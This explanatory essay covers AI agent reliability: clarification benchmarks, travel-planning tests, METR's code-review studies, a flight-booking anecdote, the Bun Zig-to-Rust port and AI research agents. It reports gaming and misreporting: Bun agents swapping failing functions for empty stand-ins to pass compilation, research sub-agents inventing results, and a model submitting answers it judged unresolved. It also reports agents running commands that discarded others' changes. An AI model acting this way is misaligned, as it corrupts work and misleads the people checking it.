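In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps that only become visible during the work. Human experts put three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks, 1,131 in all. Some were missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agent had a tool for asking a simulated colleague, who gave the missing information only if a question was about one of the planted gaps.

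Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing. They kept a task only if reference models almost never solved it without asking questions and at least one model solved it nearly 90% of the time when given all the answers. In the table, a task again counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks, complete | Database tasks, must ask | Gaps it asked about | Software tasks, complete | Software tasks, must ask | Gaps it asked about |
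|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |

Missed gaps compound much as wrong steps do. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks, which had about 3.8 gaps each. If it found each gap independently, it would find all of a task's gaps in about 15% of runs, and in at least one of three runs for about 40% of tasks. Its actual success rate was 39%. The same calculation gives 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 35%. It gives only 1% for GPT-5.4, which scored 17%. This mismatch may be because GPT-5.4 asked about every gap in a few tasks and almost none in the rest.

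An agent often has to start the work before it can notice a gap. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the database requests but could not look at the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of these gaps. Similarly, an agent booking a flight may not think to ask about a loyalty tier until it sees that the cheaper flight is with another airline.

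Models also don't always ask for missing information when they notice that they need it. According to a language model's classification of the failures, the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and showed little sign of doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it lacked something. In 45% of its failures in the category for alignment with the user's request, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

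To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues score questions by combining two measures. Recall, *R*, is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Precision, *P*, is the share of its questions that concern a gap. The combined score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. In the experiment, precision ranged from 26% to 57%, so even models that rarely asked questions asked many that didn't find a gap.

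Newer models show similar weaknesses at all three stages. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users with different habits, some of whom leave out requirements. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all models, only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were not about any requirement.

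Even a well-aimed question often didn't help. When agents asked about an omitted requirement on an information task, they met it in 10 of 33 cases. With the test's original requests, they met the same requirements 61% of the time. The simulated users limited what agents could learn by asking, so the agents may not have received every answer they needed. On tasks that required an action, agents succeeded in 14 of 20 cases after asking a well-aimed question. These counts are small, but they show that asking often doesn't guarantee much improvement.

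### Preferences and constraints that leave no trace

The missing information is often a personal preference. *UserBench* (2025) tests agents on travel planning with a simulated user who reveals preferences gradually and indirectly. It includes about a hundred preferences, such as a direct flight or a king-sized bed, with indirect ways to express each. The agent therefore has to draw out each preference and recognise it. It also has to find options in search results that contain deliberately added noise, while keeping costs down.

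An agent with access to a user's history must also decide which preferences it can infer and which it must ask about. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, distinguishes the two. The best agent uncovered only 44.3% of the information available only by asking. In the flight errand, past bookings might show that the traveller prefers aisle seats, but they would not show the time of Monday's meeting.

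The effect of missing information also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* compares requests in which a detail is ambiguous with requests in which it is missing, and estimates how much each agent would gain if it received the information it asked for. Agents did 12.5 percentage points worse when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but with the estimated gain from clarification, they did 5 points better. When a constraint was missing rather than ambiguous, they did almost 34 points worse, and clarification reduced that difference by only an estimated 0.1 points.

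This is probably because a missing goal is easier to notice than a missing constraint. An agent asked to "book something for Monday" can hardly start without asking what to book, but nothing in the flight request prompts it to ask about the employer's rule on refundable tickets. If the request had mentioned "the usual ticket rules", the agent would at least have known that such rules existed.

Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail might have led them to notice the gap. The difference may depend on what the agent can find. If a folder contains several files, an agent told to edit "the file" can pick a plausible one, but an agent told only to edit has to ask what to edit.

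### Guesses that turn out right

Agents don't always need to ask for missing information. On the software tasks in *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete versions without asking, more than any other model tested. When it could ask, it did so in only 11% of runs, and its score stayed the same. GPT-5.2 solved 69% without asking and 91% when it could ask, which it did in 81% of runs. An agent that guesses likely defaults well can therefore skip many questions, but in this case some of the questions it skipped would still have been useful.

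Agents also coped well with some kinds of missing background. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11 of the 12 tasks from which the researchers had removed context, such as domain knowledge or the recipient of a message, but only 37% of the tasks that lacked a constraint. Twelve tasks are too few for a precise success rate, but the result on them fits the view that training on text teaches models much of what people usually mean.

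An agent can reach the correct result without noticing that it lacked needed information. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives an agent frames from a user's first-person view and asks it to select an item on a website. In one part of the test, the request could refer to more than one item. Four models completed 112 runs of this kind and selected the right item in 78. The researchers read those 78 runs up to the point of selection. In 69, at least two items still fitted the request, and the agent had neither asked nor found evidence to decide between them.

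These guesses may have been better than chance. Leaving out the other nine successes, agents chose correctly in 69 of 103 runs, or 67%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two equally likely items. Some of the failures may also have had other causes. But all four models attempted the same 28 tasks, so a few easy ones could explain the difference. Someone who saw only the final result would have counted all 78 successes as equally good work, although a user who meant the other item would have received the wrong one.

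An agent can also guess and say so. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for describing how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that state their assumptions from those that treat unsupported information as established. An agent might write, "I assumed you don't need a refundable ticket." Reading that takes the traveller less attention than answering a question, and they can still object if they read it before the agent pays.

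### Training agents to ask or wait

The poor results above partly reflect how developers train and instruct models, and training can change them. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model also tested in Laban and colleagues' study, to wait to answer while an instruction was still arriving. It also trained the model to answer at the end of the conversation as it would have answered the complete instruction. Accuracy on split instructions rose from 45% to 72%, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The paper concludes that this kind of failure is "largely closeable".

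Learning to wait helps most when the missing facts will arrive later. In this test the user always supplies them, so the model never has to decide what to ask. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites other follow-up work that reduced the drop by changing how systems handle the conversation, for example by resetting the context.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask for help when a task lacked needed information. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a planted gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a further reward for the share of gaps it found. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, it asked better questions and solved more of 30 new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something general about when it lacks information,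 though 30 tasks per kind is a small test.

*CLEAT* (2026) reports higher rates on a test of vague instructions. Its trained agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions. It decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including those with complete instructions. *UserRL* (2025) turned the UserBench travel tasks into an environment for similar training. These results are evidence that agents can learn to ask. They also show that the training needs somebody who knows what information is missing and can reward the right questions.

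### When common sense becomes a checklist

TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024, shows how agents can get better at meeting unstated requirements once test designers have listed them. An agent receives a request for a multi-day trip, searches six travel databases and produces a plan. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a program then checks the plan against up to 13 constraints. Five concern what the traveller asked for, such as a budget. The other eight, called commonsense constraints, apply even if the request never mentions them. For example, a plan must not include places the agent invented (*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, 2026).

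Early scores were close to zero. A GPT-4 Turbo agent produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of the requests, according to *TREK* (2026), a newer travel test. By December 2025, *TriFlow* (2025) reported that a team of agents based on GPT-4o scored 91.1% on 180 of the older test's tasks, and 80% on the hardest group.

Small errors compound here too, because a plan passes only if it meets every constraint that applies. If all 13 constraints applied and errors were independent, an agent with a 0.6% pass rate would meet each constraint about 67% of the time, and one with a 91.1% pass rate would meet each about 99.3% of the time. More capable software around the model can raise the pass rate substantially. *HiMAP-Travel* reports that its system passed 36.8% of requests with five or more constraints, compared with 2.1% for ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

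TriFlow checks and repairs each plan up to eight times before submitting it. This is an effective way to satisfy a fixed set of rules, and a company could use it for its own travel policy. But the eight commonsense constraints became easy to check because the test's designers wrote them down. A high score shows that an agent can respect those eight, but it is little evidence that the agent would notice a constraint nobody had listed.

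### Penalties for unexpected questions

Researchers who deliberately remove information from a task usually choose gaps that matter. Pu and colleagues ranked pieces of information by how critical they seemed and how hard they would be to guess, and Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that agents could get past by guessing. A fall from 91% to 39% therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary requests contain such gaps. Laban and colleagues cite earlier research that found minor and severe underspecification equally common in ordinary chats with language models.

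Second, the scoring can penalise an agent for noticing something the researchers missed. In *HiL-Bench*, the simulated colleague replies "irrelevant question" to any question outside the list of planted gaps, and each such question lowers the agent's precision. Suppose a flight-booking test had a planted gap about the arrival time, and an agent asked whether the airline accepts bookings from AI agents. In a test written before United's ban, that question would be marked irrelevant. An agent trained on such a score would learn to stop asking it.

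Simulated users also make asking easier than it is in practice. In *LHAW* and *HiL-Bench*, they know every answer, reply at once and never change their minds. A real traveller may not know the employer's refund policy, or may give an outdated answer from memory.

### Requirements found after the work is done

A person who reviews finished work can object to something that nobody wrote down as a requirement. METR has tried to account for such conditions in its time-horizon research. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people, prior conversations and results that no program can score. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), two contractors and a researcher rated tasks for "messiness", based on features that METR expected to make tasks harder for AI agents.

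Agents did worse on messier tasks. But messier tasks also tended to take people longer, and very few short tasks were messy, so the raw comparison mixes the effects of messiness and length. METR also warns that its raters chose the messiness features partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. This would make messiness look more harmful than it is, and the ratings may predict performance less well for much older or newer models.

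In its *Research Update* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none that could be accepted into its project without further work. Four of the 15 had passed all the project's tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each submission that passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

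The task descriptions did not mention most of these requirements. But METR considered the projects well documented and judged that the tasks needed no private knowledge, so the agent could have learned many of the standards from the surrounding code. These failures are more like the unread snow forecast than the employer's rule that nobody mentioned. A standing instruction to follow the project's conventions might prevent some of them.

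In a larger comparison by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 submissions by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human submissions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the models against that rate, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI submissions that passed the tests.

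Not every rejection involved an unstated requirement. Maintainers rejected some code because it didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which better tests could have caught. They rejected other code for quality problems, such as ignoring the project's standards. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't see the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

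The gap between test scores and the maintainers' approval rate may be growing, since the approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly on average. METR calls this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points and could easily have been chance. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

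The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human-written code that their own projects had once accepted, although they rated most of it as close to acceptable. Some of the standards that the agents failed to meet may therefore depend on who reviews the work, so an agent that asked one maintainer about every requirement could still have its code rejected by another.

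## Reports from real use

People who use agents for their own purposes rarely check first that a request contains everything the agent needs. In early 2025, Grace Isford, a partner at the investment firm Lux Capital, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, to book her a Monday flight from New York to San Francisco. *Beyond the Consensus* (Isford, 2025) lists what she wanted. She needed to leave after three but avoid rush-hour traffic, arrive before midnight, and pay less than $500 to stay within her expense policy. She also wanted an aisle seat not too close to the bathroom, on United, JetBlue or American, to improve her chances of an upgrade.

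On the first attempt, Operator searched the travel site Kayak and found no flight. It didn't seem to look for United or American. On the second, it used Skyscanner and found a 5:30 p.m. departure from JFK, which would have meant travelling there in heavy traffic. Isford couldn't choose her seat, and she had to complete a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out automated visitors.

Isford blames "tiny cumulative errors that add up" and illustrates them with the formula for chained steps, but her own trial is weak evidence of compounding. Operator had the list of airlines and the instruction about traffic, and apparently failed to apply them. It never asked where she would start from, such as Manhattan or Brooklyn, which affects how long the trip to JFK takes. "Leave after three" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the flight or to when she could set off for the airport. According to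 the published write-up of Isford's talk, OpenAI had designed Operator to hand CAPTCHAs to the user, so the CAPTCHA was not an error by the agent.

Isford's request left out one of her requirements. She is a nervous flyer and would refuse to board a Boeing 737 MAX. She mentions this as a problem that could have happened but didn't. She suggests giving the agent a record of her travel preferences, which would work for this one now that she has thought of it.

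This is one investor's anecdote about two attempts with a product that OpenAI later incorporated into its ChatGPT agent. It is weak evidence of how often current agents fail, but it shows how many requirements an ordinary booking can involve.

### Later attempts to book a flight

In January 2026, the researchers Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin described watching ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, try to book a flight. According to PPC Land, the agent's visible reasoning showed that parts of the page confused it. It took much longer than a person would have, and the attempt ended in errors. Seat maps are especially hard for agents because prices may appear only after a click and seats disappear as other customers buy them. These problems look more like execution errors or missing skills than misjudgements of what the traveller wanted.

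Imas and Fradkin also describe a legal obstacle. Many websites' terms prohibit robots, and a US appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that continuing to use a site after an explicit prohibition counts as unauthorised access. An agent that fills in forms correctly could still create trouble for its user by booking on a site that prohibits agents.

In *A Short Story About an AI Agent Rebooking my Flight*, madrobot9182 (May 2026) described needing two days to replace one cancelled leg of a return trip. The booking site had handed all its customer support to AI agents. By contrast, PPC Land describes a developer's demonstration in which an open-source agent navigated Google Flights and searched for trips between Gothenburg and London. Neither account gives a success rate, so we can't tell from them whether booking has become more reliable since Isford's trial.

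### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Agents have completed far longer jobs than a flight booking. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. At Anthropic's prices for developers, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

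He spent three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model translated the code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

None of the translated code worked at first. The agents then used the compiler, which converts source code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and reports where each violation is. Rust's rules prevent many mistakes in how a program frees memory, which is why Sumner wanted to switch. At one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and the workflows divided them among the 64 agents.

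That is roughly one error for every 33 lines of the original program. A single mistake can cause several compiler errors, but even one mistake per 1,000 lines would mean more than 500 in a program of this size. At that rate, *p^n* would give the port practically no chance of success, but the formula doesn't apply here because the compiler exposed errors one by one and the agents could repair each without starting again.

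Code can compile and still do the wrong thing, so the agents also needed tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could check both versions. They make more than a million checks. When the agents first ran them on the project's build servers, 972 of about 4,200 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did. Sumner adopted the new version after every test passed on all six platforms and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped any.

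The old program also removed most of the ambiguity from the task. Sumner wanted the new version to behave the same way, so the agents could look up the right behaviour instead of working out what Bun's users would want. Even so, the checks did not catch everything:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Code freed memory that another library was still using | Execution error | A reviewing agent found it, although the code compiled |
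| Agents working in the same folder disrupted one another's changes | Context error | Sumner noticed about two minutes into the run |
| Agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins | Context error | Sumner noticed while monitoring the work |
| A necessary operation disappeared from the version for users | Execution error | It surfaced after all the tests had passed |
| A temporary limit on stored filenames stayed in the finished code | Execution error, harmful only in large projects | Real projects reached the limit |

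In the second row, some agents ran commands that temporarily remove or discard unfinished changes. These commands are safe for a programmer working alone, but not for dozens of agents sharing a folder. The third row shows an even clearer misjudgement of context. Sumner had asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and an empty function compiles, so the compiler could not expose the mistake.

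Sumner corrected both problems by changing the agents' instructions to ban the dangerous commands and to have reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows this way. The port is therefore strong evidence that agents can repair huge numbers of execution errors when good checks exist, but it is not evidence that they can manage such a project without a person who notices when they have misunderstood it.

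Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one) and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Agents may repeat this kind of error wherever the same pattern appears, rather than making it at random.

Sumner also has an interest in the result. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model before its release. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the number of a Bun version that the project had not yet officially released. This is some outside support for Sumner's statement that Claude Code already ran on the port, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

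### Good engineering, rejected research

Agents did much worse on open-ended research, even though they handled the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers and asked members of the original teams to grade the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model is used to.

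Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate allowance for experiments on graphics processors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but the agents needed no help with the engineering. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

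The original researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to small, hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that the evidence didn't support, and writing that was hard to follow. In the study of tabular data, the agent tried a few ways to detect the change, saw them fail, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

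Both agents began with reasonable ideas similar to the researchers' own early approaches but gave up on them too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to them, although it had 110 hours left. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

Before submitting, the agents could send drafts to another agent that saw only the paper and a conference review form. In 15 rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents gave the serious objections about the same weight as the many minor ones that came with them.

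Checking worked much better on factual errors in the same runs. In five cases, an agent assigned part of the work invented or misreported a result, and the coordinating agent caught every one. Comparing a reported result with the data was enough to catch a false one. A poor choice of data was harder to fix, because even after the reviewer pointed it out, the agent still had to recognise that it undermined the whole paper and start again.

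Some of the remaining failures were failures to follow instructions rather than misjudgements. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which was in the agents' instructions, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. A program could easily have caught these lapses. Fixing them would have made the papers eligible for review without making the research convincing.

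It is also unclear whether the agents lacked judgement or skill. The collaborators disagree about whether the main problem was a lack of creativity, poor reasoning, or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The agents knew the standard they had to meet, so their situation differs from the example in which a traveller never mentions a meeting. It is closer to the loyalty tier example in the flight errand, where an agent has the relevant fact but gives it too little weight.

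Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset but again ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. The repeated failures make it less likely that a single model or program was the cause.

The sample is very small, with two papers and five runs, including two early trials. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. The team released the reviews, and the logs for the paper that has since become public, so that others can check the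 team's interpretation.

The contrast with Bun suggests that the quality of the checks matters, but the cases also differ in other ways. Sumner used a different model, spent about 55 times the research agents' budget for model use, and kept correcting the process, while the research agents worked without such guidance. Running the same agent with the same budget on both kinds of work, with and without a person watching, would separate these explanations.

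### How often researchers step in

OpenAI has data from January to July 2026 on many more tasks, which its own researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI found that a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

If the same share applied to the 35% success rate mentioned earlier for such tasks, fewer than 18% of all attempts would have succeeded without anyone stepping in. Agents might have been able to succeed alone more often than that, since some of the interventions may have been unnecessary.

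A researcher might intervene to correct a wrong filename, to supply a fact missing from the request, or because they changed their mind about what they want. OpenAI's figure combines all of these, so it doesn't show how much of the help dealt with execution errors and how much with context. Sorting the messages by type would be a simple way to find out.

According to the same report, by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. They wrote code, monitored experiments and solved technical problems so often that one team stopped holding help sessions for its colleagues. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. This is consistent with agents being better at carrying out work than at deciding what matters, but researchers may also prefer to make those decisions themselves.

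Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons include OpenAI data showing that agents automate only short chunks of research, according to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

A rough calculation supports the point about short chunks. If OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours are plotted at three and six hours, a Weibull curve through them gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes. The 80% figure is extrapolated to well below the task lengths in either group, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

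Even a precise figure would not be directly comparable with METR's 80% horizons, which had already reached about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's agents work alone, whereas OpenAI's success rates include runs in which a researcher helped, so those rates overstate how well the agents would do unaided.

Other differences could make them look worse. METR's times come from people new to each project, so if OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, OpenAI would count the same task as shorter. OpenAI also estimates task times instead of measuring them, uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded, and leaves out cases with uncertain outcomes.

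Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so the success rate can stay level. METR avoids this by giving different models the same tasks, but those tasks are cleaner than most real work. The gap between the two horizons therefore doesn't measure how much messy conditions reduce reliability.

An agent that rarely finishes tasks unaided can still save a lot of time. A researcher might spend five minutes correcting it instead of an afternoon doing the work. According to Noahpinion, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI caused most of a recent acceleration in the company's progress.

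### What gets reported

Success stories can mislead when nobody reports the failures. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about AI-written papers, which are so cheap to produce that a developer can submit many, announce the ones that conferences accept and never mention the rest. In one case they cite, a workshop received three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Someone who heard only about that paper would think much better of the system than someone who knew about all three.

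The same applies to Bun. Sumner originally set aside a week to test whether the port was possible and did not expect it to work. If he had given up after that week, he would have had less reason to write about it. Other teams may have abandoned similar projects without reporting it, so we can't infer from one success how often such a port would work.

These reports also don't usually count steps in a way that would let us estimate per-step reliability. Sumner records 6,778 commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code, but one added 137,576 lines and another added a single line, so treating each commit as one step would give a meaningless value of *p*. Isford doesn't list Operator's actions, and OpenAI groups tasks by estimated hours.

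More businesses are testing agents for longer and with less control over what happens. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A trial like this can reveal problems that take weeks to appear, such as a bad order that affects the next month's stock. Its operators would need to publish what information the agent had at each decision, as well as the final accounts, to separate slips from misjudgements.

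Reports from real use also include circumstances that nobody thought to test. For example, an agent translating Bun entered a temporary value that lowered the maximum number of stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. The new version passed every test with that value because no test involved a project large enough to reach the limit, but some of Bun's users had such projects.
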